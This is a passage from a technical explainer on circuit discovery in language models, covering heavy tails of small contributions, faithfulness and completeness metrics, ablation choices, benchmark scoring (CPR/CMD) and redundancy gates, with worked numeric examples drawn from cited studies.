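This model has a clear gap in its scores, since each of the five heads contributes 60 times as much as any other component. But a circuit of those five heads keeps only 60% of the logit difference. To keep 90%, we'd have to add 150 of the 200 small components, and no threshold can do that because they all have the same score. A threshold of 0.03 gives a circuit of 5 components, and a threshold of 0.01 gives one of 205. We would have to choose the 150 arbitrarily, which we could do in about 4.5 × 10⁴⁷ ways. ACDC wouldn't solve this either, because removing each small component lowers the logit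 difference by only 0.02, so with *τ* = 0.03 on that metric it would remove all 200.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures how heavy such a tail is by multiplying each edge's share of the total score by its rank and adding up the results. For the components here, the sum is 44. It would be 3 if the five heads supplied the whole 10 in equal shares.

Measuring accuracy hides the tail of components with small contributions. A model counts as getting an IOI prompt right whenever it gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, which means the logit difference is above zero. Suppose the logit difference is normally distributed across prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that depends on which components are kept.

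| Components kept | Average logit difference | Share of the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 head | 1.2 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 heads | 2.4 | 24% | 99% |
| 5 heads | 6 | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 heads and 150 small components | 9 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 small components, no heads | 4 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| All 205 | 10 | 100% | Over 99.9% |

By accuracy, the circuit is almost complete after two heads, and everything after the fifth looks irrelevant. But the model also answers almost every prompt correctly using the small components alone. These components also affect the model's confidence, since adding 4 to the logit difference multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 55.

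Even the logit difference can fail to reflect the tail when some contributions are negative. Suppose 100 of the small components add 0.02 each and the other 100 subtract 0.02 each. These contributions cancel, so the total is 6 and the five heads now keep 100% of it. The small components still hold 40% of the total absolute score, and on prompts where only the positive half was active, the five-head circuit would leave out a contribution of 2.

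Larger negative contributions can make a boundary appear where there is none. If we add two heads that subtract 4.5 each to the original model, the total is 1. We then ablate the small components one by one, ignoring the variation between prompts for simplicity. After 49 ablations the logit difference is 0.02 and the model is right, but after 51 it is −0.02 and the model is wrong. A plot of the logit difference would show a straight line, while a plot of accuracy would stay at 100% and then drop to zero, making the components around the fiftieth look crucial. Ablating the components in a different order would make different ones look crucial.

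Yu and colleagues nevertheless recommend accuracy, because a few extreme examples can distort an average logit difference. Their completeness test offers some protection. The five heads in the original example would fail it, since the other 200 components can do the task without them. Chen and colleagues applied a similar test to their two nearly disjoint IOI circuits, and both passed. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model got about 46% of examples right, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. But the circuits' own accuracy of 100% shows only that the right name stayed ahead in every example, not how much of its lead remained.

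### Every subset of twelve neurons

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a demonstration in which it gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the model still answered "Scar" with high confidence.

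Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such an effect requires. Using smaller models and different neurons, Yavuz selected groups of 12 and tested all 4,096 subsets of each.

The first experiment used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin, the logit difference between the right option and the wrong one, by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of the subsets almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.99). The selected neurons also had similar effects on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

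Zeroing these neurons removed a constant that the model relies on, because their activity was nearly the same whatever the question. When Yavuz instead replaced their values with values from other capital questions, the margin barely moved. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular capital, so the effect of zeroing them is weaker evidence than it looks that they help the model recall capitals. Comparing them with random neurons doesn't reveal this problem, because zeroing random neurons doesn't remove the constant.

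The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to identify Simba first. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the full question. Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

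| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: range (median) | 1–6 (4) | 1–8 (2) | 1–7 (2) |
| Fit of an additive model (*R*²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

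On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subsets that flipped the answer had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. The effect grew smoothly with the number of neurons patched. The additive model fitted well here too, although the effect of patching a subset was only about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Few pairs of neurons interacted strongly.

The smooth growth matters because a flip, like accuracy, is all-or-nothing. The number of neurons needed to cause a flip depends partly on the model's initial margin. Across the three models, Yavuz found disjoint sufficient subsets for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an initial margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

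The control with other questions gave a better result than in the first experiment, but still a mixed one. Copying in values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by a median of 85% to 92%, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". The groups were still fairly specific, because they reduced the margin by only 9% to 18% when applied to other questions with values from those questions' own first steps.

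These results describe what happens inside groups of 12 neurons that Yavuz chose largely for their individual strength. They don't show how much the model's other neurons contribute, or whether a gap separates the 12 from the rest.

### Whether published scores show a gap

To find such a gap, we need the scores of all the components, which few papers describe in detail. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, compares the scores of edges inside and outside the published IOI circuit. Edges in the circuit tend to score further from zero, and only 6 edges outside it score above 0.25 or below −0.25. So researchers left out few edges with large scores. But this doesn't establish a gap, because edges in the circuit can also have small scores. The comparison also takes the published circuit, which has 1,041 edges, as the standard, and Conmy and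 colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for a place to cut. They studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between short-term and long-term options, and used EAP-IG to score individual attention heads and neurons. Most scores were close to zero, and even the highest was less than about 1% of the total. They found no "natural elbow or gap" in the scores and little justification for any particular cut-off, so they used the scores only to decide which layers to examine more closely.

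Their results looked sharper when they patched each layer's attention or MLP block as a whole. Four of these larger units accounted for most of the effect, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe them as clearly separated from the rest, but the separation is less obvious in their numbers. Patching corrupted values into the attention of layer 24 had an effect of about 0.56, and the other three units scored about 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24, so the largest drop comes after the first unit. The fifth unit had roughly half the effect of the first, which leaves little room for a gap after the fourth.

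The contrast with the scores for heads and neurons may come partly from the choice of units, since a whole layer's attention combines many heads whose separate effects are small. The two analyses also used different prompts and scoring methods. Neither study shows a boundary like the one in the compiled transformers, where ACDC found the same circuit at every threshold. Researchers can retrain a model so that fewer edges matter, but a gap that appears only after retraining doesn't show that the original model had one.

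### Behaviours made of many small rules

Some behaviours may have no small core. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple rule about numbers and no single procedure computes the answer. For example, one neuron in layer 30 follows two rules, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. The number tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05".

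A made-up example shows why a set of rules like this is hard to cut. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 135, and four neurons each add 1 to the logit of every number that fits their rule:

- between 120 and 140
- between 130 and 150
- ends in 5
- divisible by 9

Only 135 fits all four rules, so it gets 4, and no other number gets more than 2. If we ablate any one neuron, 135 still leads by 3 to 2. If we ablate any two, it ties with at least one other number. Each neuron therefore appears unnecessary on its own when we measure accuracy, although the model needs three of the four. All four contribute equally to the logits, so ranking them by that contribution gives no reason to leave out one rather than another.

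In this case a short list of neurons would be a poor explanation even if those neurons alone produced the right sum. A description of the kinds of rule involved, such as rules based on ranges or final digits, could still be short, and it would explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer without claiming that any particular few are the mechanism.

### What the leftover terms cost in a proof

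Researchers can often ignore small contributions when they describe a circuit, but not when they try to prove something about the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The models have one layer and no MLP blocks, and their task is to output the largest of several numbers.

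The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for all but the smallest tasks. Someone who understands the mechanism can write a shorter proof that treats many inputs at once, but the bound on accuracy is looser. The paper found preliminary evidence that better understanding shortens proofs, and it proposes using the tightness of the bound to measure how faithful an explanation is.

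The main obstacle was what the paper calls "compounding structureless errors". A short proof has to account for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. If those parts have no pattern that the proof can use, it has to assume the worst-case error for each one, and these errors add up.

In the earlier example with five heads, suppose we can prove only that each of the 200 small components contributes between −0.05 and 0.05. In the worst case they total −10, which outweighs the 6 from the heads, so the proof can't guarantee a single correct answer. We could tighten the bound by analysing the small components one by one, but the proof would grow with their number.

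The worst case is also very unlikely. If each small component contributed 0.05 in a random direction, the total would typically be only about 0.7 from zero, and the heads would easily outweigh it. *Compact Proofs* suggests that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Such an estimate would let researchers leave out a long tail with little loss, but only if the tail's contributions are close to independent. The estimate will be wrong on any inputs where they tend to push in the same direction.

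## Testing whether the kept components reproduce the behaviour

After choosing a circuit, researchers usually test its *faithfulness* by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The result also depends on what replaces the ablated parts, which connections are left intact, and how the researchers average over inputs.

### The faithfulness formula

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, define faithfulness as

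*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m* is the measure of the behaviour, such as the average logit difference, *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 (or 100%) means it matches the whole model.

The formula subtracts *m*(∅) because a fully ablated model may not have a logit difference of zero. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 2. If the replacement values contain no information about which name repeats, *m*(∅) is about 0 and the circuit scores 2/4, or 50%. If the values come from a prompt with the two names swapped, the fully ablated model gives the wrong name the higher logit, so *m*(∅) is about −4. A circuit with the same logit difference of 2 would then score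 (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%.

The best-known faithfulness figure is 87%, for the original IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit kept 3.10 of GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56. They didn't subtract a baseline, but this probably had little effect on the figure, since the averages they used as replacement values shouldn't favour either name.

### Scores above 100%

A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out components that push the output away from the right answer. Suppose some components add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 1, for a total of 4. A circuit with only the helpful components scores 5/4, or 125%. If we also leave out helpful components that add 1, the score falls to exactly 100%, because the omitted contributions of +1 and −1 cancel out, as in the earlier example with 200 small components.

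Such cancelling may have happened in a simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison. It had 13 heads, half as many as their main circuit, and left out the Negative Name Movers, the Backup Name Movers and three others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, an error of about 3%. The main circuit's error was 13%. On faithfulness alone we'd prefer the smaller circuit, even though it omits two heads with some of the strongest direct effects on the output. Wang and colleagues preferred the main circuit because it did better on most of their checks for missing parts.

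### How the ablation method changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Units | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features |
| What to ablate | Components, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or the value on another prompt |
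| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit doesn't specify |
| Direction | Ablate parts of a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the published IOI circuit, changing a few choices at a time. Ablating edges instead of components gave much higher scores. Replacing activations with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when components were ablated. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Depending on the combination of choices, the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. Miller and colleagues think such results would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident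 in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

The circuit also scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary...") than on those that mention it second. Its score rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average activations.

A test on another task shows that the choice of replacement values can determine the result. Given the name of a famous athlete, the model Pythia-2.8B must choose between football, baseball and basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced every component's output with an average, the model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those values carried evidence for a wrong answer. A published circuit for the task also scored 0% with those values. That circuit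 was meant only to show where the model recalls the sport, so the result doesn't refute it.

Even a network built from a known program can have two correct circuits, depending on how the test removes components. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled to output, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit if the test sets its value to zero, which destroys the information, but not if the test replaces its value with the one from another input, which changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had scored three circuit-finding methods against the circuit that includes this edge, even though the methods used or approximated replacement from another input. None of them recovered the circuit fully. After Miller and colleagues removed the edge from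 the reference circuit and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three got a perfect score.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly defines the task. If researchers set ablated activations to zero, an IOI circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, but if they use averages over similar sentences instead, the circuit only has to choose between names. So when different ablations give different circuits, each circuit may be correct for its own task. This doesn't justify every choice of ablation, however. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who specify a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges.

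### Keeping components or keeping edges

Ablating components tests a circuit's edges less strictly than ablating edges does, because the kept components can still send their outputs to one another. Suppose a circuit has components P, Q and R and edges P→Q and Q→R. If we ablate all other components, P's output still reaches R directly through the edge P→R, which isn't in the circuit. If we instead ablate all edges outside the circuit, R receives Q's clean output but P's corrupted one.

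Suppose the route through Q adds 3 to the logit difference and the direct edge P→R adds 1, for a total of 4. The circuit then scores 100% when we ablate the components outside it and 75% when we ablate the edges outside it. The problem gets worse as circuits grow. A circuit with 26 components has 325 pairs of components, and ablating only the components outside it leaves every connection among those 26 intact, even if the circuit includes only a few of those connections.

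The stricter test can give a higher score. If the direct edge subtracts 1, the model's total is 2, and the circuit scores 100% when components are ablated and 150% when edges are ablated. A similar effect could explain why the IOI circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges. They were concerned that the median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges and kept to the circuit's token positions, because that test matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely.

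Restoring clean values in a corrupted run has a similar weakness. The restored components can pass clean information along edges outside the circuit, so the output may recover partly through those edges.

### What an average hides

A circuit can match the model on average and still be wrong on most inputs. Here are three made-up prompts.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit's score |
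|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 150% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 4,100% |

The circuit scores 105% if we average the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, but 1,433% if we average the three percentages. On the first two prompts, the circuit is off by 2 in opposite directions, so the errors cancel. On the third, it is off by only 0.4, but the percentage is very large because the model's logit difference is close to zero.

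Miller and colleagues found that scores for the real IOI circuit varied widely across prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average, and they recommend reporting the worst case too.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, published in June 2026, argues that the most extreme scores give little information about the circuit. The researchers tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement and measured *unfaithfulness*, the distance between a circuit's score and 1. They found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each input, to rule out an averaged circuit suiting some inputs better than others. Most inputs in the example they examined had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20.

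The inputs with extreme scores were mostly ones where the model barely preferred one answer over the other. On those inputs, the absolute gap between the circuit's output and the model's tended to be smaller than elsewhere, so the extreme percentages came from dividing by a number close to zero.

The paper also found heavier tails on inputs where the model's preference is weak. When the preference is strong, the highest-scoring edges contribute much more, while the tail contributes only slightly more, a pattern the paper calls *selective contribution scaling*. For example, if the edges in a circuit together contribute 9 on one input and the tail contributes 1, the circuit scores 90%. If both the circuit and the tail contribute 0.5 on another input, the circuit scores only 50%, although its absolute error falls from 1 to 0.5. These correlations generally held across three tasks in GPT-2 small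 and Pythia-160M, with some exceptions on the greater-than task.

The paper describes the variation between inputs as largely benign and recommends averaging before dividing, which gives less weight to inputs where the model's preference is weak. This explains scores like the third prompt's well, but it doesn't make errors like those on the first two benign. The tail also still matters when the model's preference is weak, because a small contribution can then decide which answer the model prefers. Selective contribution scaling also makes any single cut harder to defend, because the same circuit can capture nearly all of the behaviour on one input and half of it on another.

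Scores for single inputs can also get worse as a circuit grows. On the input with the worst score, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but some larger circuits reached about 80. A small circuit can match the model's output on one input by coincidence while computing something different. To guard against this, the researchers also gave each circuit the worst score among circuits of its size or larger.

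### Statistical tests of a circuit

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random input. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
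- **Independence:** after they ablate the circuit, the remaining model's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. They added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the added edges. The circuit fails if it contains an edge for which they can reject the hypothesis that removing it does more than removing at least 90% of the random ones.

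They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. Two of the four are the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. The other two, from very small transformers, are an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

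| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Reported both ways |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, but according to its appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring edges were significant.

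Four circuits clearly failed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. But the test measures only how often a circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit that kept 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail because it would never outperform the model, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

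With enough data, a circuit with a long tail is almost certain to fail the independence test, because any information the tail carries about the task leaves some relationship between the two scores. The test can miss that relationship when there is little data, so a flawed circuit can pass. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. They measured a dependence of 0.001 for each of the induction, IOI and docstring circuits, yet the induction circuit passed with a *p*-value of 0.669 and the other two failed with 0.01. The induction circuit's pass is therefore weak evidence that it contains everything relevant.

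Minimality gives a less arbitrary threshold because it compares each edge with edges that probably do nothing. The 90% figure is still a choice, and the standard depends on the model, so an edge with a tiny effect can pass if random edges have almost none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, without much effect on faithfulness. Removing more edges from the IOI circuit sometimes improved its faithfulness and sometimes worsened it, which they attribute to complications such as the Negative Name Movers.

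They also designed two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. This rules out luck, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random circuit that omits a tenth of the edges will probably omit some important ones.

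For the other test, they ablated the circuits. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating the same number of random edges from outside it. But when they used values from corrupted prompts, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the *whole model*. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality. Overall, they describe the published circuits as far from random, but short of the ideal.

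### Scoring circuits of every size

All these tests apply to a circuit of one size, so a different threshold could change the result. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They plot the scores against size and summarise the curve with two numbers:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
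- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line at *f* = 1. Zero is best.

There are two measures, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want to find the components that help a model perform a task, which CPR rewards. Others want to find everything that affects the behaviour, including components that work against it, and CMD suits that aim better.

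To see how the measures can disagree, take two methods and only four sizes.

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.145 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.23 |

We compute each area by joining the points with straight lines. For method A, the average height is 0.4 over the first tenth of the axis, 0.85 over the next four tenths and 0.95 over the last half, so CPR is 0.04 + 0.34 + 0.475 = 0.855. Method A's curve never exceeds 1, so its CMD is 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. Method B's circuits leave out opposing components, which gives it a better CPR but a worse CMD than method A.

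Mueller and colleagues compare circuits made of components with circuits made of edges by counting each component as all of its outgoing edges. Including one head therefore uses up many edges, so component circuits do poorly.

In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the part on circuits, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from several existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues discarded edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples of the data, and controlled how many positive edges each circuit contained. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the model instead of single edges. The table compares these entries with older methods on the IOI task.

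| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CPR, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | – | 0.72 | – |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching, edges (EAP) | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Activation patching, edges | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
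| Mondorf and colleagues' largest combination | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Brunello and colleagues | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The new entries generally matched or beat the older methods. One exception was Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, where Nikankin and colleagues' method had a CMD of 0.45 and plain EAP had a better score of 0.09. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure.

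Activation patching did badly on Qwen-2.5 even though it measures the effect of each edge exactly. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it ablates each edge alone, so it can miss joint effects. In a small model they trained to do IOI with a known circuit, activation patching ranked the circuit's edges worse than chance.

The CPR and CMD figures for a method can't come from the same circuits. On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's CPR is 1.85, so its circuits averaged 185% faithfulness. Those circuits would be at least 0.85 away from the model on average, but EAP-IG's CMD is 0.03. A researcher can get both results from one set of scores by ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. On the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG's CPR is 3.20, so circuits that do well on CPR may behave very differently from the model.

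A low CMD doesn't guarantee a small circuit either. Suppose a method's circuits reproduce none of the behaviour until they contain 2% of the edges (about 650 in GPT-2 small) and match the model perfectly from 5% onwards. Its CMD would be only about 0.035, because these sizes cover so little of the size axis. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the best methods could therefore reflect large differences among circuits small enough that people might understand them.

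### Whether the curve is a graded account

Drawing such a curve requires a ranking of all the edges, so the benchmark already uses something close to a graded circuit. Entrants in the 2025 competition could submit a numerical score for every edge, and the organisers then cut the list of edges to nine different sizes.

However, the benchmark uses only the order of those scores. If an entrant squared every positive score, the gaps between edges would change greatly, but the circuits and results would stay the same. Every point on the curve also comes from a hard circuit. The curve shows how much of the behaviour recovers as groups of edges are restored in one order, and the same edges could receive more or less credit in a different order.

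The shape of the curve can still help show whether a boundary exists. In the earlier model with five heads and 200 small components, faithfulness rises to 60% over the first 2.4% of components, then climbs in a straight line to 100%. The bend marks the gap between the heads and the small components, and its height shows how much a circuit of only the five heads would miss.

CPR and CMD discard this shape. Suppose one curve stays at 0 until a quarter of the edges are included and then jumps to 1, while another rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first half of the edges and stays there. Both have a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25, but only the curve with the jump suggests a natural cutoff.

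## Testing for missing parts and backup mechanisms

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still leave out components that the model uses for it. In the toy model with two interchangeable pairs, either pair alone is fully faithful, although the model contains both. Researchers therefore also test for *completeness*, the extent to which a circuit includes everything the model uses for the behaviour.

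### Two definitions of completeness

Wang and colleagues define completeness by comparing the circuit with the model as they ablate parts of both. Take any set *K* of components in the circuit *C*, ablate it from the circuit and from the full model *M*, and compare the average logit differences, *F*:

incompleteness for *K* = | *F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*) |

A circuit is complete if this number is small for every *K*. In the two-pair model, let *C* be one of the pairs and let *K* be all of *C*. Removing *K* reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 while the model's stays at 4, so the incompleteness is 4.

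The 26 heads in the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. At one second per comparison, testing them all would take more than two years. A circuit of 68 edges, such as the one ACDC found for the greater-than task, has about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample of sets. Incompleteness was low when they removed random sets of heads or one whole class at a time. But when they built *K* one head at a time, choosing heads to maximize incompleteness, the incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The simpler 13-head circuit did worse than the main circuit on random sets and whole classes, but the two did about equally badly in the targeted search. Low incompleteness on a sample of sets therefore doesn't prove that a circuit is complete, because a set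 outside the sample may show that it isn't.

Even testing every subset could miss omitted components whose contributions always cancel out.

Under another definition, which takes less computation to test, a circuit is complete if ablating all of it destroys the behaviour. Yu and colleagues use this definition, as does *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Testing it amounts to checking Wang and colleagues' condition for a single set, the entire circuit.

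A circuit can easily pass this test even if it is missing parts. GPT-2 small does IOI badly if its first MLP block is ablated, so a "circuit" consisting of that block alone might pass. The test would probably also fail to detect that the Backup Name Movers were missing from the IOI circuit. They seem to depend on the S-Inhibition heads, so ablating the rest of the circuit would disable them too.

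### Two senders and three gates

Suppose components A and B both feed a third component, which adds 1 to the logit difference when both are active and 0 when neither is. Chen, Yang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the two senders might combine:

- **OR:** either sender is enough to produce the full 1.
- **AND:** the third component adds nothing unless both senders are active.
- **ADDER:** each sender adds 0.5.

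We can test a sender in two ways. *Noising* starts with a clean run and ablates the sender. *Denoising* starts with a corrupted run, in which neither sender is active, and restores one.

| | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating A alone (noising) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gain from restoring A alone (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
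| Interaction between A and B | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Noising makes both senders in the OR gate look irrelevant, and denoising does the same to both senders in the AND gate. The Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over all orders of restoration, is 0.5 for each sender in every case. We can see from it that the senders matter, but not whether ablating A would do nothing or destroy the behaviour. A graded circuit with one score per component can therefore miss redundancy, just as a hard circuit can.

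The remedy is to measure how components interact:

interaction = (loss from ablating both) − (loss from ablating A) − (loss from ablating B)

A positive interaction means that either sender can substitute for the other, and a negative one means that each depends on the other. With only two senders, the interaction also equals A's denoising gain minus its noising loss. Adding the gain and loss gives twice A's Shapley value. This sum is 1 for all three gates, so researchers have to keep the gain and loss separate to tell the gates apart.

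Larger groups are harder to analyse. If any one of three senders is enough, ablating one or two of them has no effect, so the interaction between every pair is zero. Only ablating all three reveals that they matter. GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples, and there are far more groups of larger sizes.

### Sorting real edges into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small. They ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning with noising and again with denoising, and kept the two circuits about the same size. They labeled an edge AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appeared in both.

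To check the labels on the IOI task, they removed either one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. For ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one. We'd expect these patterns if the labels are broadly right.

They also built circuits that combined noising and denoising. On IOI, greater-than and an agreement task, removing these circuits hurt performance more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The difference was largest for EAP, which scores each edge with all the others intact and so can't detect an OR gate. ACDC usually finds one of the gate's edges, and which one depends on the search order, as in the two-pair model. Edge Pruning also tends to find one, but which one depends on the masks'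 starting values.

Combining the two directions also made the circuits somewhat more stable. The average number of edges that differed between 1,000-edge IOI circuits found with different random seeds fell by about 22 for ACDC, 90 for Edge Pruning and 5 for EAP. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, though, the combined circuits were no more faithful than the noising-only ones.

The gates in the IOI circuit are partly interpretable. OR gates mostly receive edges from heads of the same class, as when several Induction heads feed one S-Inhibition head, whereas AND gates mostly receive edges from different classes. For example, a Name Mover needs input from both S-Inhibition and Induction heads. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

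How common each gate is depends on the method. With ACDC, AND, OR and ADDER edges were about equally common. EAP found far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges and few of the other two. These proportions don't measure how much of GPT-2 small's computation is redundant. Making the circuits the same size also affects the counts. If two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in one must equal the number found only in the other, so AND and OR edges would be equally common whatever the model was doing. Chen, Yang and colleagues matched the sizes only approximately, but this still makes the two counts more similar.

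The labels also depend on a threshold. Suppose either of two senders alone produces an output of 0.7 and the two together produce 1. Ablating one while the other is intact lowers the output by 0.3, and restoring one when both are ablated raises it by 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, only the denoising circuit includes the senders, so they form an OR gate. With a threshold of 0.2, both circuits include them, so they form an ADDER gate. Neither label reflects their partial redundancy, which the interaction measures as 0.4.

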